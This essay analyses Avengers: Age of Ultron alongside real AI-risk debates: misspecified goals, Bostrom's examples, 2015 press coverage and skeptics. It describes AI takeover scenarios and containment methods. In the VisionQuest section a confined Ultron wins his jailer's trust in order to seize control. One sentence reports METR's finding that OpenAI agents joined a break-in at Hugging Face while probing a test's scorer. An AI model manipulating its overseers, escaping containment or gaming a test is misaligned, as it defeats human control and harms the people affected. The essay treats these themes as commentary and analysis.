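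Vision behaves differently from these machines. He tells the team that he doesn't want to kill Ultron, who is unique and in pain, but that Ultron's pain will roll over the Earth and so he must be destroyed. Vision weighs one thing he cares about against another and regrets the loss. He also insists that none of them can win without the others, while Ultron would say this only about copies of himself.

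Caring about many things is an advantage. The extreme solutions that Russell warned about come from whatever an objective leaves out, and someone who cares about people, their company, and even an enemy's feelings leaves out less. The difficulty is then deciding how much weight to give each. In *Avengers: Infinity War*, Vision offers to die so that the team can destroy the gem before Thanos gets it. Rogers refuses because they don't trade lives, and Thanos gets the gem anyway. Both men are on the side of life, so that phrase doesn't settle which of them is right.

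In a 2021 episode of *What If...?*, Vision gives one person far too much weight. Wanda has become a zombie in a world overrun by them. Vision finds a cure that works on other people but not on her, and because he loves her, he lures survivors to his base and feeds them to her. Bettany once said, while discussing Vision in *Civil War*, that the only way to guarantee loyalty is love. The zombie episode has other writers and a different version of the character, but it's a fair warning that loyalty to one person can do great harm to everyone else.

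Broad values don't really avoid misspecification. Vision says he is "on the side of life," and he escapes the problem because nobody gave him that phrase as an order. He uses it to summarize, for frightened people in a hurry, judgments he already makes well, and neither Stark nor anyone else could say where he got them. A developer who typed the phrase into a new machine would not give it those judgments.

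### The talk in the forest

After the battle, Vision finds Ultron's last body among the trees. He says that Ultron is afraid of death. Ultron sneers that Stark asked for a savior and settled for a slave. Vision says he supposes they are both disappointments, and Ultron laughs and agrees.

Vision, the film's good AI, departs from his makers' plans as much as Ultron does. Stark wanted a guardian when he created Ultron, and Ultron wanted the body that became Vision for himself. Stark also wanted J.A.R.V.I.S. back, but Vision says he isn't J.A.R.V.I.S. and tells the team he is "not what you intended."

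Vision then says that humans are odd, because they treat order and chaos as opposites and try to control what can't be controlled, "but there is grace in their failings." He thinks Ultron missed that. Ultron replies that humans are doomed. Vision agrees, but says that a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts, and that it is a privilege to be among them.

Vision agrees with Ultron that humanity is doomed, and he doesn't think Ultron has misread the evidence. Both know the record of human wars, but Ultron wants to replace people with something better, while Vision wants to keep them company. More intelligence or more reading wouldn't have changed Ultron's mind, because the two don't disagree about any fact that reading could settle.

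Vision's answer also addresses Ultron's old complaint that people won't change, because Vision doesn't require them to improve. But his calm acceptance that humanity is doomed might not fully reassure people who need a guardian, since someone who finds doomed things beautiful could simply watch them end. Vision evidently doesn't reason this way, since he has spent the day carrying people out of danger, but nothing in his speech rules it out.

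Ultron calls Vision unbearably naive, and Vision replies that he was born yesterday. Ultron then attacks, and the film cuts to a flash of light among the trees.

### A remedy or a second gamble

A better AI was arguably the right remedy for a bad one. In Sokovia, Vision forces Ultron off the internet, so Ultron has nowhere to escape to when his robots are destroyed. None of the others could do this, no matter how many robots Thor and the Hulk smashed.

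The decision to wake Vision may have been sensible. Let *q* be the chance of beating Ultron without Vision, *r* the chance of beating him with a friendly Vision, and *p* the chance that Vision is friendly. If an unfriendly Vision means certain defeat, waking him gives the team a *pr* chance of winning, so they should do it if *p* is greater than *q*/*r*. If *r* is 80 percent and *q* is 10 percent, Vision needs more than a one-in-eight chance of being friendly. If *r* stays the same but *q* is 60 percent, he needs more than a three-in-four chance.

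The case for creating Vision depends nearly entirely on *q*, which Thor puts close to zero when he tells the team that they can't defeat Ultron without Vision. If he's right, almost any gamble is worth taking. But Stark had argued for Ultron in the same way. He thought that Earth had no chance against the aliens, so he gave little thought to how likely Ultron was to be friendly. Someone who is frightened enough can easily conclude that *q* is low. The team had a far better reason to think so the second time, because they faced an actual enemy with a plan to end the world, while Stark had been acting on a bad dream.

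Ventura takes a less favorable view of the remedy in his Philosophy Now essay. He argues that the Avengers overcome the harmful effects of progress "by accelerating progress," and that this is the paradox the French thinker Jacques Ellul found in modern technology. People develop new technology to solve the problems that older technology created, but it has side effects of its own, which require still newer technology. Ventura thinks Banner makes the same point when he complains of a loop. He also borrows the social critic Ivan Illich's idea that each such fix leaves people more dependent, because by then they have no other way out.

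According to the essay, Whedon shows the paradox "in spite of the guaranteed happy ending," and an industrial society can only speed up innovation and hope for a suitable technological twist. Vision is such a twist. The essay doesn't say that the heroes were lucky, but Stark and Banner had no more idea why Vision came out kind than why Ultron came out murderous. Their bet could have been sensible and still have been won by luck.

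But Ventura doesn't recommend stopping. He dismisses a peaceful retreat from growth as over-optimistic, and he recalls a comic in which Wolverine goes back in time and kills Ultron's inventor. This creates a world where magic has defeated technology, which Ventura considers far worse. He describes the trap well but gives Rogers, who wanted to shut the Cradle down, no alternative to suggest.

The film alone gives Ventura's loop little support, because Vision causes no trouble in it, but later stories show side effects of creating him. In *Infinity War*, Thanos's lieutenants hunt him for the gem in his forehead. In the series *WandaVision* (2021), his death drives Wanda to trap a New Jersey town inside her fantasy of a life with him, and a government agency rebuilds his body as a weapon and sends it to kill her. Waking him was still not a mistake, since without him Ultron might have wiped out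 humanity.

### *VisionQuest*

An eight-part series that brings the two AIs back together will premiere on October 13, 2026, according to The Walt Disney Company's *Marvel Television's 'VisionQuest'*. The showrunner, Terry Matalas, had wanted their talk in the forest to last another two hours, and decided to make that the show. Bettany said there are two kinds of robot story, *Pinocchio* and *Frankenstein*, and that he wanted a mixture of both.

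*VisionQuest* changes the end of the 2015 film. According to The Direct's *Marvel Retcons Avengers*, Vision saved a copy of Ultron's code before destroying his body, and has kept it locked in an upstairs room of his own mind. Matalas calls this mercy in GamesRadar+'s *VisionQuest showrunner confirms Vision saved Ultron "at the last moment"*. He got the idea from Vision's reluctance to kill and the way the film cuts away, so it is a later writer's invention and not evidence of what Whedon meant.

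Keeping the copy makes Vision a much more awkward model of a trustworthy AI. He had told the Avengers that they must destroy every trace of Ultron. Asked whether Vision ever told them about the copy, Matalas said it didn't feel like "a smart call for Vision." So the one newcomer who could lift the hammer kept a machine that had tried to kill everyone and hid it from his teammates, much as Stark had hidden the original. ComicBook.com's *VisionQuest's Avengers* argues that the mercy suits his character but makes him responsible, in a sense, for whatever Ultron does next.

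Ultron next does what Bostrom would have predicted of a confined machine with a sympathetic jailer. According to The Direct's *Ultron Finally Became What Tony Stark Built Him For*, he spends the first half of the season earning Vision's trust. Then, during a fight with an android named Jocasta, he persuades Vision to hand over their shared body by promising to get them out safely and not to kill her. Ultron then locks up the other AIs in Vision's mind and sings the *Pinocchio* song again.

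By the finale, Ultron has fallen in love with Jocasta. After a man named Virgil Horton shoots her, Ultron resolves to wipe out humanity so that nobody else will have to feel what he feels, according to Indulgexpress' *VisionQuest finale*. He now wants to end grief instead of war, and human extinction would literally achieve either goal. Vision traps him in a simulated sitcom and pleads with him while the simulation burns out both their minds. At the last moment, Ultron shuts down the swarm of tiny robots he had sent to kill everyone.

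/Film's *VisionQuest's Finale Finally Pays Off A Story Marvel Started* takes Ultron's choice to spare everyone as a sign that he can be redeemed, since Vision has helped him see what life has to offer. GamesRadar+'s *VisionQuest episode 8 ending explained* is more skeptical, noting that Ultron faced oblivion either way and that Vision's most sincere pleas didn't seem to get through. If Ultron was certain to die, sparing everyone gained him nothing, which would favor the kinder reading. But he survived in a few robots that nobody had counted, so perhaps he knew he would. He phones Vision to say that he plans to either visit the world's art galleries or burn them down, and that it's a coin flip.

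## How commentators linked the film to Musk's and Hawking's warnings

Journalists writing about *Age of Ultron* in the spring of 2015 could quote several famous people who had recently warned about real AI. They mostly chose the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, whose warnings came in this order:

- May 2014: Hawking and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, start from a new Johnny Depp film and argue that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Stuart Russell is one of Hawking's three co-authors.
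- June 2014: Musk tells the business channel CNBC that he invests in AI companies to keep an eye on them.
- August 2, 2014: Musk recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and calls AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes."
- October 24, 2014: Answering a question from the audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk says AI is probably our biggest existential threat, compares building it to "summoning the demon," and suggests that governments regulate it. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) adds that he was so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.
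- December 2, 2014: Hawking says that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." In BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the question that set him off is about the new software that helps him speak.
- January 11, 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, releases an open letter on the risks of AI, as World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) reports. Hawking, Musk and hundreds of others sign it.
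- January 15, 2015: CSER (2015), a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk that Musk advises, announces that he is giving $10 million for research on safe AI. The Future of Life Institute will hand out the grants.
- January 28, 2015: Gates writes on Reddit that he agrees with Musk and doesn't understand why some people are not concerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) notes that he had said a week earlier that he wasn't trying to stop the technology or slow it down.

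Whedon can't have taken his story from any of these warnings. He announced Ultron as the villain at Comic-Con in July 2013, as GamesRadar's *Joss Whedon talks Avengers 2 villain Ultron* (2013) reported, ten months before Hawking's article. Filming had ended by August 2014, before Musk spoke at MIT and Hawking spoke to the BBC.

There is little sign that the film prompted the warnings either. Hawking and his co-authors wrote about *Transcendence*, and Musk named the books he had been reading. (A writer for the technology site SlashGear guessed that Musk must have seen *Transcendence* too, although his tweet gives Bostrom's book as the reason.)

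The Associated Press's *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' stars discuss the positive effects, drawbacks of technology* quotes a cast member who thought the timing was no accident. The actor says the film popped up in "the collective subconscious of the culture" just as Musk and Hawking were speaking out. A more ordinary explanation is that AI was in the news. IBM's Watson had won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. That may explain why editors wanted articles about Ultron, but it doesn't explain the character's origin, since he dates from 1968.

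### Musk as Tony Stark

Journalists had compared Musk to Tony Stark for years, and Musk appears briefly as himself in *Iron Man 2* (2010). His warnings about AI gave them a new reason to make the comparison. SlashGear's *Elon Musk AI Warning Bolsters Iron Man Image* cited his August tweet and suggested that he must be excited about *Age of Ultron*. ShortList covered his appearance at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco under the headline *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*.

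The first trailer came out on October 22, 2014, two days before Musk's remarks at MIT. In *The Next 'Avengers' Movie Might Demonize Artificial Intelligence All Over Again*, written for Business Insider that week, Smith said that Musk had inspired the Stark of the films. This exaggerates Musk's influence. Jon Favreau, who directed *Iron Man*, said in 2016 that Musk had influenced some elements of the character, according to Danshyna's *Robert Downey Jr. says Elon Musk needs to «control his behavior more»* (2024). Stark first appeared in a comic book in 1963, eight years before Musk was born.

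The comparison to Stark is awkward for Musk because Stark builds Ultron. Smith notes the irony only briefly, writing that a character inspired by Musk inadvertently creates a maniacal AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, published on October 27, likens Stark's warnings about high-tech weapons in the wrong hands to Musk's warnings about AI.

In *Elon Musk Is Afraid We Might Create Ultron* (October 2014), Dan Van Winkle jokes that Musk is now officially Tony Stark and that whoever came up with this viral marketing for the film deserves a raise. He adds that "our real-world Tony Stark" is at least having his second thoughts before the disaster. The writers who quoted Musk in 2015 treated him as an authority or a scaremonger, and seem not to have mentioned his resemblance to Stark.

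The comparison with Stark was worth pursuing because Musk was also funding the technology he feared. He, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain able to think like a person. Stark fears an attack from space and funds a dangerous machine to prevent it. But Musk described his fear in public and asked for regulation beforehand, whereas Stark tells only Banner about his plan until Ultron is loose, and accepts the idea of oversight only in the next film. Musk later looked more like Stark, after he helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

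Musk's demon also fits the gem well, and better than it fits the mission. In the stories he has in mind, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he summons. The demon is hostile before anyone asks it for anything, so wording the request better wouldn't help him.

### Malice, independence and logic

Most people who wrote about the film and real AI agreed that Ultron stood for a danger, but they described quite different dangers.

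Smith says that Musk and Hawking had warned about machines "somehow programmed to be malicious," but neither man says this in the remarks Smith quotes. Musk compares AI to nuclear weapons, and Hawking and his co-authors write that its long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Smith comes closer to describing a misspecified objective near the end, when he asks what would happen if robots chose their own objectives and people became an "obstacle." A machine could well harm people without malice if they stood between it and its objective. But in Smith's scenario the robots choose the objective themselves, so the harm doesn't come from people specifying it badly.

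In *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Discover* on the day the film opened in America, Zehr (2015) says that Ultron wants to survive and to bring peace and order to the universe, and plans to do so by eliminating all other intelligent life. This is nearly a complete description of a misspecified goal, but Zehr doesn't ask how the goal could have been stated better. He quotes Musk, Gates and Hawking, and concludes that their concern is AI's freedom from human regulation.

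He takes his remedy from the computer scientist Susan Epstein, who proposes deliberately building less capable machines and leaving people the jobs they do better. This might also help with a badly worded goal, because a machine that can't finish anything alone has to keep bringing its work to a person, who may notice that its plan for peace is destructive.

Zehr also misreports Hawking's article, writing that it says AI could be the "worst mistake in history." Hawking and his co-authors use that phrase for the mistake of dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They were hopeful about what such machines could do for us, and put the eradication of war, Stark's goal too, high on their list of possible benefits.

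Zehr cites a DeepMind program as evidence that machines are starting to think for themselves. It learned to play video games, many of them better than people do. He says the point was to see whether it could carry lessons from one game to another, but DeepMind trained it afresh on each game, so only the learning method carried over. The program learned by trying to raise its score, so it would have been a good way to introduce the problem that a score can fail to capture what designers want. Zehr concludes from it only that a program can do things its programmer never prepared it for.

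Godwin focuses more on how little we might understand a superior intelligence than on its independence. Following Bostrom, he thinks one could be as far beyond us as we are beyond monkeys, or insects. He lists ways to contain it, such as cutting its connections, keeping it away from factories and running it on a slow processor, but doubts that any of them would work. He considers it impossible to halt the research.

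He draws his own suggestion from the film, that the answer to rogue AI may be to "raise your children well," as J.A.R.V.I.S. learned his ethics over many years at Stark's side and became Vision. This is at least the right kind of answer to a misspecified goal, because a parent doesn't have to write down everything a child should care about. It wouldn't satisfy Soares, who worries about systems that seem to have learned the lesson until their circumstances change.

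The idea that Ultron kills people to save something appears in many articles, usually as a cliché. The Diamondback (2015), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, says the program decides that the only way to save humans is to eradicate them, and describes the film as one about a tool that people can no longer wield. Shmoop says Ultron concludes that humanity is its own worst enemy, mentions Hawking and Musk, and wonders how anyone will predict how AI evolves. Ventura similarly thinks that a machine that learns fast enough will sooner or later decide to save the planet by subjugating or destroying us, and he says Stark would have known this if he had seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. None of the three explains what Stark should have asked for instead.

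The computer scientist Peter McOwan nearly reaches the explanation in *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us* (2015). He calls Ultron's reasoning "death-by-logic" and compares it to that of a computer that prefers a stopped clock to one that runs two seconds slow, because the stopped clock is right twice a day.

The computer picks the stopped clock because someone scored clocks by how often they show exactly the right time, when they wanted the one with the smallest average error. On the first score, the stopped clock gets two points a day and the slow one gets none. On the second, the slow clock is out by two seconds and the stopped one by about three hours. McOwan blames "brittle logic" combined with indifference to life, and says that today's systems are different because they can handle uncertainty. But the computer's logic is correct, and a computer that handled uncertainty very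 well would still pick the stopped clock if it had the wrong score.

At a London conference that May, Hawking said that computers will overtake humans within the next hundred years, and that when this happens, "we need to make sure the computers have goals aligned with ours." Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015) quotes the remark and opens by picturing people who have seen *Age of Ultron* shifting uncomfortably in their seats. The article doesn't connect Hawking's call for aligned goals to the film's story of a machine with the wrong goal. The headline also attributes to Hawking a prediction that robots will seize control, which he didn't make in this remark.

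Other articles used Ultron to explain how far AI had come. Hitech News' *Is Ultron inevitable?* (2015) shares a video in which PBS science presenter Joe Hanson points out that AI already runs traffic signals and the electrical grid. 33rd Square's *How Dangerous is Artificial Intelligence?* (2015) credits Bostrom's book with much of the recent debate. Live Science's *How Real-Life AI Rivals 'Ultron'* opened a series on that year's film robots. In The Mary Sue's *Sci-Fi Science* (2015), Nina Nesseth describes how Arthur Samuel had a computer play checkers against itself thousands of times until it could beat champions. She thinks a real Ultron would need a better grip, better vision, weapons and durable hardware to be dangerous, but she doesn't discuss what goals it might have.

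### Bostrom's interview with *Popular Science*

Popular Science is the clearest example of an outlet that explained the problem of a badly specified goal and applied it to Ultron, as a case of perverse instantiation. Its writer talked to Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

In two of Bostrom's examples, human extinction is only a side effect. An AI trying to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the whole solar system into a computer. It would use every atom it could get, including those in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. An AI built to make as many paper clips as possible might turn the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paper clips.

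Neither of these goals involves people, but peace does. Ultron's story may feel more like a betrayal because a peacekeeper should care about people, while nobody would expect a paper-clip machine to.

To show what Ultron is like, *Popular Science* made its case too easy by joining two lines from the trailers, one about saving the world and one about "your extinction." Together, the lines give Ultron a mission and a conclusion, but the finished film has no such speech. The best-known application of Bostrom's idea to the film therefore fits the trailers better than the film.

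Besides having a machine work out what we value, Bostrom describes three ways to shape what it wants:

- Give it rules, like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Someone has to choose the rules and then express them in computer code.
- Give it a modest goal. Someone still has to define what it means to have little effect on the world.
- Start with an AI that is not superintelligent, make sure it is benevolent, and then increase its intelligence without corrupting it.

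Stark tries none of these methods with Ultron, whose goal of world peace is extremely ambitious. But he tries something like the third with Vision when he adds the gem to J.A.R.V.I.S., who isn't superintelligent and seems benevolent. The hard part of this method is making sure that the gem won't corrupt J.A.R.V.I.S., and Stark has no way to do that.

The Opus blog post *Avengers: Age of Ultron and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* also explains the problem well. It answers critics who thought Ultron turned evil too quickly by quoting at length from a 2013 article by Ross Andersen. Bostrom told Andersen that an AI is like a hurricane, strong but indifferent. An AI that plays chess will be ruthless only on the board, but if it acts in the physical world, "you need to be very specific about the goals you give it." Andersen also spoke to a researcher named Dewey, who said that fully carrying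 out most motivations "is incompatible with human existence." A machine might tear up the Earth to make solar panels, and consider us about as much as we consider ant colonies when we put up a building.

A reader could learn more about misspecified goals from the post than from most of the magazines. However, the blogger used the quotations to defend the speed of Ultron's rise and didn't apply them to the orders Ultron was given.

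### The skeptics

*Popular Science* also published *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* some weeks before the film came out. The article told readers to expect an onslaught of think pieces about a problem that "happens to not be a problem at all." Its writer did expect AI to hurt people, but by being very stupid.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, gave the main example. A lender's algorithm might turn down many people because it had found that they used a mainly African American social network. Nobody would have meant to discriminate, and because the law requires someone to be at fault, there might be "a lot of victims without perpetrators." Calo had the same worry about war. If an armed robot loses contact with its operator during a firefight and carries on, it may kill people who are trying to surrender. An officer is responsible for subordinates only if he has effective control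 over them, and he may not have it over the robot.

Two roboticists added that people expect too much of machines. Alan Winfield said we are "pathological anthropomorphizers" who see intentions in anything that moves, and Tony Stentz warned that factory workers could get hurt if they misjudge what the robot beside them can do. Calo and Winfield had signed the same open letter as Musk and Hawking. Winfield said AI safety was about unintended consequences and had "nothing to do with preventing superintelligent AI from taking over the world."

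These are good reasons to worry about stupid machines, but the writer is wrong that they have nothing in common with Ultron. Calo's lender wants to know who will repay a loan. The algorithm finds something that correlates with not repaying and uses it, because nobody specified which clues were off limits. Its goal was misspecified, as Ultron's was. Bostrom also described unintended consequences like Winfield's, but from a much cleverer machine.

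The Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, presented a fuller argument in April 2015. Its *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?* contrasts the views of James Barrat, a documentary maker who had written a book about the end of the human era, with those of Daniel Weld and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, AI researchers at the University of Washington.

Weld thinks the threat is so distant, if it exists at all, that internet crime and the loss of privacy deserve attention first. He compares computers to idiot savants, far better than people at arithmetic and indexing but incapable of the "nuanced, subtle judgments" that make up 99.9 percent of what people can do. He says the doomsayers imagine AI as one integrated ability, like a human brain, when it is a collection of separate skills. He also finds it far-fetched that a machine would "come up with free will,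 motivation and try to hurt us." He would worry more about an asteroid hitting the Earth, which is similar to Ultron's plan in the film, or about biotechnology.

Hajishirzi doesn't think AI will ever turn evil. She also says AI capable of acting against its designers is at least 25 years away.

These 2015 estimates have held up poorly. Computers now make many judgments of the kind Weld had in mind, and METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Hajishirzi's remark about evil has held up better, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

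Barrat replies that fiction has made us complacent, because in Hollywood "humans always win." He points to drones that can kill without a human decision, and to the trading firm Knight Capital, whose algorithms lost $460 million by mistake in August 2012. He says errors like that won't be acceptable when such programs run missile defense and the water supply. In the long run, he expects a superintelligence to try to survive and to pursue its goals with great power and creativity. He also expects it to run in the cloud, so people won't be able to unplug it.

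Barrat gives the better answer on motivation. Weld and Hajishirzi argue against a machine that develops a will of its own and turns on us, which is the rebellion reading of the film. Barrat's machine would try to stay on without any such change, because it has a goal, as Soares's broom might. The Knight Capital example is weaker because it shows ordinary software going wrong, which Weld had never denied could happen.

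While explaining what he and others are doing about a risk he considers very small, Weld also says that researchers have struggled to turn Asimov's laws into working code and that nobody has figured out how to program ethics. But if nobody can program ethics, a machine doesn't need free will to do something terrible, and the risk depends mostly on how capable it becomes. Weld had more expertise than Barrat on how capable machines would become, but he turned out to be too cautious.

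The Monitor cited an older objection from the investor Roger McNamee, who had responded to Musk on CNBC in June 2014. McNamee thought worrying about AI was "irrelevant" when the government was spying on everyone and starting wars it couldn't win. He also thought we would probably pollute the planet beyond repair before AI worked.

*Avengers: Age of Ultron and Ex Machina*, a column on the technology site GeekWire, calls Musk, Hawking and Gates fearmongers and says that wealth, fame and brains give nobody special knowledge of the future. That criticism is fair, since none of the three was an AI researcher, but Hawking's co-author Russell had written a standard textbook on AI. The columnist argues that people will direct any really destructive software, and that there is no sign a machine would adopt "the destruction of mankind" as its goal. Bostrom would agree with the last point. In his example,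 an AI that assists a mathematician has no interest in destroying mankind but takes the solar system apart to settle a question about numbers.

McOwan's doubts are more practical. An AI that wanted to rule the world would have to bring together bank computers, self-service tills and refrigerators. Different companies build these in different programming languages, so he sees no reason for them to work together without a lot of human help. He thinks this is about as likely as the alien spaceship in *Independence Day* being compatible with an Apple computer. His argument is weaker now than it was in 2015, because a program can now read another program's instructions in plain English.

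*would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?*, a late May 2015 post on the blog World of Weird Things, objects that writers always blame the machine and leave out the people responsible for it. In its summary of the film, Ultron must wipe people out because his mission is to save the world and people are violent. The post argues that a real machine might turn on us because "the programmers made a mistake" or because they built it to be malicious. Its writer thinks it absurd to predict what a superintelligence will do while ignoring how anyone would build one, and he expects the errors in human knowledge to limit even the cleverest program.

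Even so, the blogger reluctantly sides with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on one point. The writer Zeljko Svedic had suggested that a superior machine would go away and ignore us. The blogger replies that it would need space and energy that people control, so conflict is more likely than a peaceful separation. He meant to mock the fears about Ultron, but he ends up describing a programming mistake and a fight over resources, which is close to what the people he was mocking believe.

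### Who was quoted, and what they explained

| Source | People cited on AI | Main danger | Is a badly specified goal explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashGear | Musk, Hawking, Bostrom | AI getting out of hand | No |
| Smith | Thiel, Musk, Hawking | Malicious programming, people as obstacles | Partly |
| Van Winkle | Musk | A demon nobody can control | No |
| Popular Science (*Unintelligence*) | Calo, Winfield, Stentz | Stupid machines with real power | No, though Calo's loans are an example |
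| Motion Picture Association | Barrat, Gates, Weld, Hajishirzi | A machine that wants to survive | Partly |
| Zehr | Musk, Gates, Hawking, Epstein | Independence from people | No |
| Godwin | Bostrom | A mind we can't understand or contain | In passing |
| Popular Science (interview) | Bostrom | A goal carried out too literally | Yes, and applied to Ultron |
| Opus | Bostrom, Dewey | Indifference and sudden growth | Yes, but not applied to Ultron's orders |
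| GeekWire | Musk, Hawking, Gates, Thiel, Kurzweil | People who misuse software | No |
| Silicon UK | Hawking, Musk | Machines that overtake us | Only in Hawking's phrase |
| World of Weird Things | Yudkowsky, Svedic | Designers' mistakes, fights over resources | Partly |
| The Conversation (McOwan) | None | Brittle logic | Nearly, with the clocks |

Musk, Gates and Hawking did little to explain why a machine with a peaceful mission might kill people. They mostly told journalists how large the danger was, in remarks short enough to fit beside a picture of Ultron, as a Manchester University course page does with Gates. Hawking's phrase about aligned goals was the exception, and it came after the film had opened. Writers who wanted an explanation had to ask someone like Bostrom and give him space to describe his paper clip thought experiment.

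## What audiences could and did take from the film

Few people who saw *Age of Ultron* had read an interview with Nick Bostrom, so most had to get the idea of a badly specified goal from the film itself. We can estimate fairly well how many people saw the film, but it is much harder to tell what they understood, because viewers could enjoy it without understanding why Ultron wanted to kill everyone.

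### Tickets sold

The film took $459,005,868 in the United States and Canada, which the industry treats as one domestic market, according to The Numbers. The average ticket in 2015 cost $8.43, according to MPAA's *Theatrical Market Statistics 2015* (2016), an annual report by the studios' trade group. Dividing the gross by the price gives the number of tickets:

$459,005,868 ÷ $8.43 = about 54.4 million

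A University of California, San Francisco database of smoking in films lists 54,449,094 tickets. The same division gives exactly that number, so the listing does not count as independent confirmation.

The average ticket price for April to June is a better basis for estimating admissions than the full-year average, because the film had earned nearly 99 percent of its domestic gross by the end of June. Digital Trends' *The average movie ticket price reached an all time high last quarter* (2015) reported that average as $8.61, a record for any quarter. At that price, the film sold 53.3 million tickets. This may be an overestimate, because 3D and IMAX showings cost more. If the average viewer paid $10, the total falls to 45.9 million.

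These figures include Canada. Americans make up about nine-tenths of the two countries' population, and if they also bought nine-tenths of the tickets, US admissions came to about 48 million at the spring price, or 41 million at $10. That is roughly one ticket for every seven Americans. The number of viewers differs from the number of tickets because some people went twice and others first saw the film at home. Americans spent an estimated $92 million on the discs, and the film has been streaming for years. Two-thirds of the box office came from other countries.

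The MPAA also published some facts about the audience from PostTrak, a survey of moviegoers at 21 theaters that questions at least 800 people on the first weekend of a general-audience film. The audience for *Age of Ultron* was 58 percent male, against an average of 50 percent for the films in the survey. We would have learned more from asking these viewers why Ultron wanted to kill everyone than from all the rest of the evidence. No survey that asked this is widely known, so we have to rely on what viewers saw and on the few who wrote down what they thought.

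### What viewers had to go on

In the short synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes and Apple TV, Stark "jump-starts a dormant peacekeeping program," things "go terribly awry," and the Avengers must fight "a technological terror hell-bent on human extinction." The synopsis gives the program's goal and the result but doesn't explain how one led to the other, so a reader could attribute the failure to a malfunction, sabotage or the AI's bad temper.

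The Disney+ synopsis conveys the paradox better, because even someone who had never seen the film could understand it from the line about "world peace" and mass extinction. But the synopsis puts "world peace" in quotation marks, so a reader might also suspect that Ultron only claims to want it.

The film explains Ultron's mission quickly. *Film Comment*'s review says we learn "in passing" that Stark and Banner have been working on a defense program, in a film that "never gets out of media res." *Christianity Today*, which liked the film much more, also complained that Whedon leaves too few pauses to process the action. The film sold about 22 million tickets on its opening weekend. Most of those viewers couldn't yet ask a friend to explain it, but many had seen the trailers, which stated Ultron's purpose more plainly than the film does.

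Even a viewer who catches every line has to decide what the moral is. An obvious one is that people are so violent that a clever machine would want to be rid of us, which makes Ultron a harsh judge of humanity. In the misspecification reading, the fault lies in what Stark asked for.

The two morals are easy to confuse because both begin with a machine that reads about our wars. The difference is clear if we imagine that humanity reformed and fought only one small war a century. A judge might be impressed and let us live, but a machine that scored the world by counting wars would still try to kill us to bring the count to zero. A viewer who concludes that we should be kinder to each other has learned something, but not how to give a machine a goal.

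### The test screenings

Tom Hiddleston's account of the test screenings is the nearest thing to a report of what ordinary viewers thought. He said that people who saw Loki in the film assumed he was controlling Ultron. The Playlist's *Tom Hiddleston Says Loki Was Cut From 'Avengers* gives a fuller version. Hiddleston had spent one day shooting a dream sequence of Thor's. Kevin Feige then phoned to tell him that audiences had "over-emphasized Loki's role" and that his presence was upsetting their expectations.

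Hiddleston was repeating what a producer had told him, and he doesn't say how many viewers made the mistake or what anyone had asked them. Those viewers had also watched a version of the film that nobody else saw. Their mistake was reasonable, since the scepter used to be Loki's.

Viewers who had just watched two scientists build a peacekeeping machine apparently looked for a villain behind it, and settled on Loki after one brief appearance. If Loki was giving the orders, Ultron was a weapon in the wrong hands rather than a badly instructed machine or an angry son, and Stark's wording didn't matter.

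Hiddleston agreed with cutting Loki once he had seen the finished film. Entertainment Tonight's *Tom Hiddleston Reveals the Real Reason Loki Wasn't in 'Avengers'* quotes him as saying, "Ultron was the bad guy, that was important." But removing Loki did not help explain why Ultron acted as he did.

### Six reviews

Critics are not typical viewers, but they have to describe a film's plot while they still remember it. Six reviews from 2015 split evenly on Ultron's motive.

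Two accounts describe a mission gone wrong. Helen O'Hara's review in *Empire* opens with a summary in which Stark wants to keep the world permanently safe, and Ultron "decides that safety is best ensured" by wiping out the Avengers and humanity. *The Diamondback*, a student newspaper, similarly described Ultron as eradicating humans to save them.

Two reviews describe Ultron as hostile to humanity. The blog Cinema Romantico says he looks at the Earth, "sees a cesspool of anti-intellectuals," and declares that they must die because they can't evolve. *Christianity Today* describes him as a sinful child whose vendetta against the Avengers grows into a judgment on everyone.

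The other two introduce Ultron without giving him a motive. ReelViews calls Ultron a weak villain with a "generic genocidal scheme." According to the subheading of Geoffrey Macnab's review in *The Independent*, Ultron and his robots aren't "real" enough to be worthy opponents.

The two-two-two split is weak evidence. The sample is six reviews that weren't chosen at random, and only some come from major outlets. The count also relies on how each critic introduces or sums up Ultron, and a critic who first calls his scheme generic may explain it well later in the review. Sorting the reviews takes some judgment too. Ultron's contempt for people who can't evolve might have grown out of his peacekeeping mission, in which case Cinema Romantico belongs partly with *Empire*.

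The count shows that both readings were available to people who saw the film when it came out. The word "generic" may be the most useful evidence in it. Audiences had spent decades watching stories about robots trying to exterminate humanity, and a viewer who has seen enough of them may no longer expect the robot to have a reason.

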